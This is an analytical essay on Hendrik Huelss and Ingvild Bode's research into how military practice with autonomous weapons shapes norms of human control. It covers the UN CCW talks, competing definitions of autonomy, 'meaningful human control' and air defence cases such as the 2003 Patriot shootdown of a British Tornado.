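# Hendrik Huelss and Ingvild Bode on the limits of formal arms control for autonomous weapons

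## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the two scholars

Hendrik Huelss and Ingvild Bode are scholars of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark who study how weapons with autonomous functions change what states accept in war. They argue that militaries already set standards for human control over force when they design, test, train with and use such weapons, while diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva discuss future machines. They began making their case publicly with an essay in 2017. In 2023 they called for binding law, but they consider the Geneva talks too slow and too narrow to deal with the standards militaries are setting. In November 2026 the states in Geneva ended another conference by agreeing to keep talking for two more years.

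### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war) all use definitions of this kind. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses almost the same words. The definition covers only what the weapon does after launch, so a fairly simple machine can meet it without being intelligent.

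The British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft. It reserved "autonomous" for a system that could understand a commander's broader intent and work out for itself how to achieve the desired result. It called a machine that followed preset rules in response to its sensors "automated".

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that is also a missile, shows how much the two definitions differ. Its newer version can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar, and attack what it finds without operator action after launch. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but under the British one it was an automated weapon, and autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

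The British distinction is hard to defend. Engineers now train many systems on data instead of writing out their rules, so "follows preset rules" no longer identifies the simple machines. Even a weapon with fixed rules can surprise its operators, because its behaviour also depends on its surroundings. But the American definition also has a weakness, because it covers the Harpy, defences against incoming rockets and arguably even landmines, which raise very different worries.

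At the Geneva talks, whether there is anything to regulate yet depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Russia's delegation argued in 2016 that no standard definition existed and that these were "non-operational weapons", according to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings. The project description for Huelss and Bode's later research, published on the EU database CORDIS, begins with more than 130 systems already in use that can autonomously track targets. Their use makes it difficult to treat the whole subject as a matter for the future, although the figure is not a count of autonomous weapons, because a system that tracks targets autonomously may not attack them autonomously.

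### How the subject reached the UN

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that dates from 1981 and took effect in 1983. Blanchard and Goussac describe it as a framework that applies two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, to specific weapons. The first rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the second forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Five protocols set out the detailed rules on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

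The member states meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years, and United Nations rules let other states and non-governmental organisations attend as observers. Blanchard and Goussac point out that the choice of forum directs the discussion towards a subset of humanitarian law, while most states regard wider questions of international security as outside the group's remit.

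Human rights experts and campaigners raised the issue before diplomats did. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about "lethal robotic technology" in 2010. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged states to adopt national moratoriums in an April 2013 report. Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW discuss the issue, and in November 2013 its members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts.

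All of these warnings were about predicted technology. Blanchard and Goussac explain that the autonomous weapons that existed at the time had caused little legal or ethical alarm, especially among the public. They add that seeing autonomous weapons as "future weapons" influenced how states responded to Heyns. So the focus on future technology that Huelss and Bode criticise was already present when the talks began.

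Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They negotiated nothing at these meetings, and the chairs wrote the reports "under their own responsibility", according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). At that conference, in December 2016, the members replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all member states and to others who wished to take part. The United States had argued beforehand that a formal group was premature. Campaigners were hopeful, and Stop Killer Robots, in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, counted 89 nations that supported the decision and noted that earlier expert groups had led to new protocols.

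The group's mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", not to negotiate a treaty. The GGE first met for five days in November 2017, four years after Heyns's report, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that its work should not hamper civilian research. The first two conclusions restated existing law.

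### Why a few states can block a result

The CCW decides by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states with the most advanced weapons programmes can therefore veto rules for those programmes.

In 2021 the GGE met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any movement towards legally binding measures at the review conference that December. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes another session, which ran until three in the morning, and blames both countries for objecting even to references to human control. Reaching Critical Will is a campaign group, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*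 (2026) also attributes the outcome of November 2026 to American and Russian opposition.

The GGE has sometimes reached consensus. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. In September 2026 it adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible instrument, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. Both times, the states left open whether the result would ever become binding law. They seem able to agree on a good deal of text as long as they do not have to settle its legal force.

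There is also a case for tolerating the consensus rule, since a treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would not limit their arsenals. Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that supporters of a binding treaty have kept parallel discussions in New York modest to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum.

### Meaningful human control

The delegations have come closest to agreeing on "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep a substantive role in decisions to use force. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 put it at the centre of the debate in April 2013.

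Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to the British government. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called it only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 saw that the minister's promise was too weak to rule this out. Someone always sets a mission's parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so there is always "human control" in that minimal sense.

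The organisation Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In November 2013 the organisation asked delegates in Geneva at what point human control ceases to be meaningful, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013).

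The phrase "meaningful human control" spread, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on its content. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a commander who chooses a Harpy's search area and moment of launch has some control over the weapon, but has not judged the particular radar that it hits.

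The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, made the fullest early attempt to explain what meaningful human control involves. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. That person's control is only nominal, because they formally decide but lack the time, information or mental capacity to judge.

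From there they set out the conditions that strengthen human control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable within known limits.
- It is reliable, and when it malfunctions it degrades gradually instead of failing catastrophically.
- It is transparent, so that an operator can find out which goals and reasoning lie behind its actions.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use.
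- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable, including those in the organisations that produce the system.

Roff and Moyes wanted these conditions to shape design and training before a war, attacks during it and accountability afterwards. If designers build a system to be opaque, a commander cannot make up for that during an attack.

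A delegate can use the list to decide what to ask about a weapon, but not to judge which answers are good enough. Roff and Moyes require "sufficient" predictability, information and accountability, and concede that the level is difficult to specify. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. For systems faster than human reactions, they allow another system or process to intervene, so the condition meant to secure a human role can be met without a human.

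The term "attack" causes more trouble. Roff and Moyes insist that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, where the fighting happens. But the law does not specify how far apart the targets of a single attack may be or how long it may last. A military could describe a day of strikes across a whole region as one attack and claim that one human decision covered all of it. Roff and Moyes saw this danger and proposed meaningful human control to address it, but their proposal still depends on what counts as an attack. A later study, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, contains the blunter verdict on meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

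In the briefing paper, Roff and Moyes asked how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that soldiers already have only limited control over some existing weapons. They left the question, which bears directly on Huelss and Bode's work, for others to answer.

### Norms and the AutoNorms project

Huelss and Bode approach that question through the concept of a norm, a shared understanding of what conduct is appropriate. A treaty rule has an agreed text, binds the states that accept it and makes a breach unlawful, but a norm exists whenever the people concerned treat a way of acting as proper, whether or not it is written into law. A norm may support the law, go further than the law or quietly weaken it.

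A written rule sometimes comes before the practice it governs. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding lasers before these weapons could become an ordinary part of war, so the rule was already there to guide conduct.

Norms can also develop from what states do. By 2013 navies were operating ship-mounted guns that used sensor data to fire at incoming missiles. Article 36 noted the argument that these guns were legal because the operator understood the sensor and controlled where and for how long it ran. No CCW protocol had established that this was enough human control. The standard developed through the use of the guns, and British doctrine gave no guidance on its limits.

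To show that a norm exists, a researcher needs evidence that those involved follow a practice and that they regard it as appropriate. Conduct alone is not enough, because a navy may do something for convenience or because its equipment allows nothing else. Much of Huelss and Bode's case therefore depends on evidence that those involved regard the practice as appropriate.

Huelss was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Kent from 2016 to 2020 and is now an associate professor at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies. He and Bode set out their theory in a 2018 article in the *Review of International Studies* and published a book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, in 2022. Bode led the AutoNorms project from August 2020 to July 2026, with Huelss as senior researcher and a small team. The project was supported by the European Research Council,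 the EU's main funder of basic research.

In the plan on CORDIS, the team objected that existing research tied norms mainly to international law and looked for their origins in formal deliberation between states. AutoNorms would study how "standards of appropriateness" appear and change through practices in four settings: the military, international politics (including diplomacy), technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the popular imagination. The project would cover the United States, China, Japan and Russia, but not Israel, which makes the Harpy.

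## 2017 to 2019: the argument that weapons already in use change the rules

In October 2017, a month before the GGE first met, Bode and Huelss (2017) published the essay "Why 'Stupid' Machines Matter" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In August, experts on robotics and artificial intelligence had sent the CCW an open letter asking its members to protect the world from autonomous weapons. Budget problems had already delayed the GGE's first meeting twice. Bode and Huelss feared that states would deploy the weapons before diplomats could agree on a ban.

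Huelss and Bode complained that lawyers and diplomats asked how norms could regulate autonomous weapons, but rarely how the weapons could change norms. They also thought observers paid too much attention to sophisticated future machines, partly because of the *Terminator* films. This focus made it seem reasonable to wait and see whether "killer robots" ever arrived.

Bode and Huelss used "stupid" weapons to mean weapons without advanced artificial intelligence. In basic robotics, an automated machine follows a fixed sequence of actions, while an autonomous one acts on what its sensors detect, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. This level of autonomy is enough to put human control of a weapon in doubt, and Bode and Huelss pointed out that it already existed. The broad definition of autonomy suited their argument because it included the weapons whose effect on norms they thought others had overlooked.

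### The British definition

Bode and Huelss took their main example from the UK Government's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), a doctrine publication for the armed forces. It contains the strict British definition, which required an understanding of "higher-level intent and direction" that no existing weapon had. The government had also declared that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Under the doctrine, this pledge ruled out only machines that nobody could yet build, so the Ministry of Defence could develop its own version of the Harpy and call it automated without breaking the pledge.

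Bode and Huelss called the result "a weak moratorium". Like Article 36 before them, they doubted the government's promise of human control and asked whether a programmer who wrote a weapon's algorithm would count as the person who set its "appropriate parameters".

Huelss and Bode were right that the high threshold for autonomy weakens the pledge, but probably wrong about when the ministry set it. The essay says the 2017 doctrine raised the threshold. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, added that the phrase about higher-level intent departed from the ministry's 2011 definition. But Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, cites an April 2016 paper by Article 36 among the criticisms of that phrase. The ministry therefore seems to have set the high threshold before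 2017. The earlier date doesn't make the pledge any stronger, but it means the threshold is not evidence that the ministry changed its definition as the technology advanced towards it.

The government has since withdrawn the doctrine and replaced it with *UK Air Power*. The definition lapsed, but Watts found the pledge repeated in the November 2022 version. Watts, who had worked on the AutoNorms project until 2022, recommended that Britain align its definition with the American one.

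The Lords committee proposed a similar definition in December 2023, but the government refused to adopt any definition. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) explains that people tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that the government considered this a threat to British defence interests. The government also objected that such a definition could cover weapons whose autonomous functions the military had blocked.

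So Britain went from a definition that covered no existing weapon to no definition at all, and outsiders could not tell in either case what it had promised not to build. Watts gives the example of the Switchblade 300, a small American drone that British forces have ordered. It circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The manufacturer says an operator must approve each strike, but company officials have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If the company upgraded the drone, the government would have no official definition for deciding whether the pledge covered the new version.

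### Why militaries might come to prefer autonomy

The essay's explanation of how weapons change norms depends on procedural norms, the standards inside an organisation for the proper way of doing things. In a military, these standards often concern efficiency and effectiveness. The argument runs as follows:

1. Autonomy helps a weapon to react faster, operate for longer or strike more precisely.
2. Procedural norms reward these qualities, which gives militaries a reason to remove people from the moment of decision.
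3. Deployment spreads.
4. Legal and ethical norms yield to the new routine or adapt to it.

Autonomous weapons are faster for some tasks. A remotely controlled weapon has to send information to a person and wait for a command, and an enemy can interfere with the link. An autonomous weapon processes the information on board, which avoids both problems. Bode and Huelss also mention cost, since the United States spent an estimated $213 billion on medical and disability payments to veterans between 2001 and 2016.

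The advantage disappears for other tasks. Software cannot interpret a face or a gesture as a soldier can, and the tests that Bode and Huelss describe took place in "clean" settings with no civilians. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of nuclear attack was false. New weapons can also fail to work. According to Watts, Britain called off plans to send its own loitering drone, Fire Shadow, to Afghanistan in 2012 because of doubts about the drone's reliability, and later cancelled it at a loss of £95 million.

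Procedural norms also may not favour autonomy. Armies value obedience and a clear chain of command as well as speed, and an officer who wants control has good reason to distrust a weapon that picks its own targets. Bode and Huelss concede this, noting that the US military cancelled several programmes after considerable investment and quoting a description of its "cultural disinclination" to hand attack decisions to software. They answer that development is nevertheless heading towards autonomy, and that once one military gains an advantage, others will feel pressure to follow.

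That is a forecast, though a plausible one for rivals of similar strength. The essay quotes a US Marine Corps lawyer who thought that human decision-making might "prove counterproductive" against such a rival. Watts sees the same reasoning in British policy, which appears to assume that Britain must build these weapons if its adversaries do. But this explanation relies more on fear than on procedural norms, since a government can copy a rival's weapon out of fear without believing that the weapon is proper.

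The 2018 article lists weapons as evidence that deployment was spreading. One is the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition operated by Israel, India and Azerbaijan. According to media reports, Azerbaijan used it in a deadly attack on a bus in April 2016, during the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. South Korea had a sentry gun on its northern border that could, in theory, detect and shoot a person without an operator's involvement.

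However, many of these weapons can switch between modes, and Bode and Huelss could not establish how readily the sentry gun could operate autonomously. Watts, who later helped to compile catalogues of such systems, concluded that public sources are generally not enough to verify the operator's part in a strike. The article is also inconsistent, because it counts autonomous weapons among those already deployed but describes fully autonomous systems, which select targets independently, as "not yet operational". Its evidence shows that militaries were acquiring the capability, but it provides much less information about how they routinely used it.

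### Drones and submarines as precedents

Bode and Huelss used history to support their most important claim, that law and ethics give way. They argued that American drone strikes had made a new way of killing seem normal. Drones protected American troops and seemed to allow "surgical" attacks, so they became the preferred weapon against terrorism abroad, although many lawyers doubted that the strikes were legal. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States.

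The drone campaign shows that a government can make a legally doubtful practice routine and popular at home. It is a weaker precedent for autonomy because people fly these drones remotely. According to the essay, such aircraft also do not necessarily bring the gains in reaction time or precision that are supposed to drive the process. The most disputed part of the campaign was the policy of killing suspects in other countries, which a government could pursue with other weapons. The dispute over legality also continued, so the older norm evidently kept some of its force.

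The submarine precedent came from Lin (2017), who had written in the *Bulletin* a month earlier that states ignored the humanitarian limits on submarine warfare when the limits reduced combat effectiveness. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before bringing its passengers, crew and papers to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. A later conference confirmed the rule in 1936.

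The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025) reports that unrestricted submarine warfare took place in every theatre of the Second World War. It also reports that the Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Doenitz on charges that included the submarine campaign, but that none of his ten-year sentence was for it.

The submarine case is good evidence that military advantage can defeat a clear legal rule, but it does not show procedural norms slowly changing the law. States wrote the rule after the First World War, when German submarines had sunk more than 5,000 ships, so they knew what they were forbidding. They then broke it in a war for survival. The tribunal still treated the rule as law, though it imposed no punishment for the breach.

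In New America's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016), the strategist Peter Singer draws on the same history when asked whether any standard would hold against an equally strong enemy with fully autonomous weapons. A treaty would face that test in a major war, regardless of what militaries had done in peacetime.

Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, considers submarines and drone strikes together with anti-personnel landmines. Landmines are a counterexample, because a negotiated treaty reversed the acceptance they had gained through use. Armies had used these mines for generations and regarded them as lawful and useful. Campaigners then collected evidence from field hospitals about the people the mines had maimed, and in 1997 a group of states agreed on a ban outside the CCW. Over the next two decades, the ban nearly ended the use, production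 and trade of the mines.

### Whether law can come first

States made law in advance when they banned blinding lasers, and they had done the same with expanding bullets in 1899. The United States opposed the laser ban before becoming one of its leading supporters. On this view, the slow start in Geneva was a reason to press harder for a treaty.

Bode and Huelss accepted that states might one day ban some types of autonomous weapon. But they doubted that a general ban was achievable, because autonomy is hard to define and the technology keeps changing. The comparison with lasers supports their doubt. A blinding laser causes one recognisable and widely feared injury, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, often without changing how it looks or what wounds it causes.

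Campaigners could avoid much of this difficulty with a different strategy. A treaty could require human control over every weapon, so that nobody would have to agree on which machines to prohibit. Its supporters could appeal to human dignity instead of arguing that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which better technology might make less convincing. They could also press for majority voting, because the CCW's consensus rule is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require.

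The 2018 article contains an answer to the first of these proposals. Bode and Huelss expected the content of meaningful human control to "arguably emerge in practice", which implies that states could sign a treaty requiring such control and leave militaries to decide what it meant. This is a strong objection to a vague treaty, but a weaker one to a treaty that specifies what an operator must know and how much time the operator must have. They had no answer to majority voting, which would at least remove the veto, although outvoted states could still refuse to join.

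Bode and Huelss also discussed the claim that autonomous weapons might make "better soldiers", free of fear and anger. They regarded the claim as hypothetical and worried that it would encourage deployment. But if such weapons did kill fewer civilians, a change in norms would have some merit. Bode and Huelss accepted that militaries and lawyers would then find the weapons appropriate, but doubted that the public would let machines decide who dies.

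### When common conduct becomes a norm

The 2018 article also gave the essay's argument a theoretical basis. Bode and Huelss were writing for constructivists, scholars who study how shared ideas shape what states do. Constructivists had mostly examined fundamental norms, such as human rights, and tended to treat procedures as ways to carry them out. Bode and Huelss argued that procedures can also shape the norms. For example, the law may require force to be proportionate, but a crew's routine for checking targets helps determine what counts as proportionate in an actual attack.

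They therefore rejected the view that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it guides. But if a common practice is enough to make a norm, the claim that practices change norms is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. If a common practice is not enough, they still need evidence of approval.

Bode and Huelss conceded that drone strikes fell far short of customary international law, which requires consistent practice by states and a belief that the law demands or allows it. But they argued that the strikes still created a status quo that was harder to challenge. That may well be true, but people can find a practice hard to challenge without believing that it is right.

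Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, made the difficulty worse. The article separates legal norms, which prohibit, and ethical norms, which prescribe, from procedural norms, which grow out of what is normal. Huelss defined a normal action as statistically average behaviour, but an action can be average without anyone having approved of it. The article's best evidence is instead a case in which somebody in authority judged the conduct and accepted it. After an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British jet in 2003, the crew was found to have done nothing wrong because it had followed procedure.

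Huelss also extended the argument from weapons to the data behind them. SKYNET, an American surveillance programme, used machine learning to search the records of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for unusual patterns. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of travel and phone calls he made for his reporting. Huelss concluded that an algorithm, rather than a political decision, now defined who counted as a legitimate target.

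The example shows how software can influence an attack long before anyone fires, even if a person makes the final decision. It does not show that the norm had changed, because almost anyone would call the identification of Zaidan a mistake, and that judgment relies on a standard that did not come from the software. Huelss also uses "normal" for both the habits of phone users and the habits of militaries, and evidence about phone users proves little about militaries.

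None of the three texts contains much advice. The 2017 essay ends with a call for the trend to "be monitored much more closely", but doesn't specify who should do this, what militaries should disclose or what should happen if the findings were bad. The 2018 article repeats this call, and in 2019 Huelss called awareness "a first step towards a possible political response". This was too vague to give a diplomat in Geneva a negotiating position or help an officer change a training course. Some of the vagueness is excusable because this was early work that set out a research programme. But if militaries were already setting the standards, monitoring alone would only record the change. The AutoNorms project later gave Bode and Huelss the means to start the monitoring themselves.

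## 2020 to 2023: air defence systems as evidence, and the call for binding law

The AutoNorms project took much of its early evidence from air defence systems, which use radar, computers and missiles or guns to protect ships, bases and cities from air attack. Computers had done much of this work for decades, so the systems offered a long record of how soldiers and machines share decisions in war. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, a February 2021 essay published by E-International Relations, Bode and Huelss explained why this record mattered to the Geneva talks.

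### Norms made in talks and norms made in use

Bode and Huelss divide the practices that produce norms into deliberative and non-deliberative ones. Deliberative practices result from reflection or negotiation, as when diplomats argue over the wording of a rule on human control. Non-deliberative practices are what militaries do when they develop, test and deploy weapons, usually without stating the standard they follow. For example, engineers who give an operator ten seconds to cancel a launch also set a standard for how much thought a launch needs, even if they never discuss it.

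Military and diplomatic practice shape norms at the same time, but the military practice began decades earlier. Air defence systems and cruise missiles with some autonomous functions had been in service for twenty or thirty years. Bode and Huelss argue that the use of these weapons has already created an understanding of how much human control is enough, which makes it harder for diplomats to agree on a stricter one. In their earlier texts, they used procedural norms to explain why militaries want autonomy. In the essay, they also explain where the resulting standard forms.

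"Non-deliberative" is a poor name for some of these practices. Staff officers deliberate when they draft rules of engagement (the orders on when soldiers may fire), and so do boards of inquiry when they weigh evidence at length. This work differs from diplomacy mainly in that outsiders rarely see it. The project's later report, CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, makes a better distinction, between operational practice and public deliberation.

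### How a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado

The essay's main example, which Huelss had already used in 2019, is the Patriot, an American air defence system from the 1980s. The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software sorts them into aircraft and various kinds of missile by their flight path and other features. Operators in a control station see the results as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, they decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once they have set the system to "ready", it can fire unless they stop it. The battery can also send an aircraft a coded signal, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

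In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado was returning from Iraq and began its descent towards its base from about 18,000 feet.
2. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery.
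3. The battery sent an IFF signal and received no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The operators knew that the software had identified a missile and that the object had not responded to an IFF query. They lacked almost all the information that could have made them doubt the identification. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery did not have the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators saw little of the wider air traffic.

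The software's criteria were also too broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked direct links to headquarters, not that it had machine autonomy.

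On 2 April Patriots also shot down a US Navy jet, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system's performance and published a short summary of its classified report. The panel found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

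The panel's third criticism was that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The panel called for more operator involvement and control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

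Bode and Huelss quote a stronger verdict, that the Patriots had "too much autonomy". This wording comes from a SpaceNews article and is not in the panel's public summary.

The Tornado case is a clear example of nominal human control, because people made the decision but had no good way to judge the target. How far automation was responsible is less certain. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and a crew with a simpler weapon might also have fired at an aircraft that did not answer. But the automation made the situation worse by giving the crew a definite but wrong identification, which their training encouraged them to believe.

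### How little time a supervisor has

The Patriot crew had a minute to deal with one target. Bode and Huelss cite SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) on a much more demanding case, the S-400, a Russian air defence system that can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. They ask whether a human operator could meaningfully supervise this. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) put the S-400's response time, from detecting a target to engaging it, at nine to ten seconds.

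The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that one person supervises the system and that all the targets appear together.

| Supervisor's task | Time available | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every engagement at the system's own speed | 10 seconds | 36 | 0.28 seconds |
| Judge every engagement in the minute the Patriot crew had | 60 seconds | 36 | 1.7 seconds |
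| Look once at every tracked object | 60 seconds | 300 | 0.2 seconds |

A real crew may include several operators, the targets may arrive one after another, and an officer might judge a whole group of missiles at once. But at full capacity nobody could consider each target individually. Public sources do not show how often Russian crews use the system this way.

Bode and Huelss also cite SIPRI's count of at least 154 weapon systems in use with autonomous functions that support targeting. The count includes systems in which software helps to identify, track, prioritise or select targets and, in some cases, to attack them. Like the project's own figure of more than 130, it is not a count of autonomous weapons. SIPRI counted types of system, so the figure does not show how many of each type militaries own or which modes their crews use.

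Researchers at SIPRI found that autonomous targeting, which dates from the 1970s, quickly becomes less reliable in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. They concluded that people must keep the final say over targeting decisions.

### The study of 28 air defence systems

Bode and Watts published their study in February 2021 with Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated, from short-range naval guns to defences against ballistic missiles. They drew on manufacturers' material, government publications, think-tank reports and the press to describe each system's automated and autonomous functions and how upgrades had changed them. They used response time and the number of targets a system could handle at once as rough indicators of human control.

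They then examined five cases in which air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. Two were the Patriot cases, and the other three were airliners:

- The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.
- A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.
- An Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

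In all, 764 people died on the three airliners.

Several short-range systems took about six seconds from detection to engagement. Over successive upgrades, operators had gone from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts describe their remaining role as minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do until something goes wrong, and must then understand the software, the situation and the target within seconds. Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions.

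The catalogue is better evidence of what these systems can do than of how crews use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not be sure of the systems' exact capabilities or rules of engagement, and that crews may leave automatic functions unused. All five cases are failures, so they cannot show how often operators catch mistakes.

Automation also does not clearly explain all five cases. It is uncertain which mode the Buk was in. Iran said its operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, which suggests the system was in manual mode, because the software probably would not have confused the two. The *Vincennes* crew disregarded correct information on their displays, so more trust in the machine might have saved the passengers. Bode and Watts take this as evidence that operators must judge exactly how far to trust a system and often lack the knowledge to do so.

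According to its report on CORDIS, the AutoNorms project concluded more generally that military practice has produced a norm by which a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force is considered "appropriate" and "normal". The team published this finding in articles, policy reports and Bode and Huelss's 2022 book.

### Whether silence shows acceptance

Bode and Huelss infer approval of operators' small role from a lack of objections, since evidence that the role is small does not show that anyone approves of it. They wrote in 2021 that nobody had questioned the use of the Patriot over its fatal accidents, or contested the S-400 because of its limited human control.

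Huelss and Bode were mistaken about the Patriot. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quoted the physicist Theodore Postol, who said there was no reason to fire at any aircraft because Iraq's air force was grounded. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and the Pentagon panel said the Patriot's operating methods were poorly suited to the war. The US military then required Patriot crews to get permission from an air force authority before firing.

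Bode and Watts put the argument more carefully. They accept that the accidents led to tactical changes, but argue that states never reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. Patriot crews received slightly longer training of much the same kind, and a US Army review intended to secure human control did not significantly change training. This is better evidence than silence, because officials knew about the problem and corrected only part of it. But they may have regretted the practice and tolerated it because they saw no other way to stop a ballistic missile.

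There is also explicit approval, which is stronger evidence. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2018 and 2019 the United States presented the Phalanx, a naval gun, and the Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, to the GGE as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It reasoned that they work within tight limits, target munitions instead of people and allow a person to intervene.

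If a leading military power and its critics both accept these weapons, there is probably a norm, but it concerns shooting down incoming missiles and rockets. The evidence does not show that it extends to attacks on people.

### Why older weapons stay out of the talks

Diplomats in Geneva rarely examine such systems closely. The GGE's official subject is "emerging technologies", and states call older weapons "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems" to keep them out of the discussion. Russia says existing systems do not belong in the debate, but its delegates cite experience with them as evidence that autonomy has benefits.

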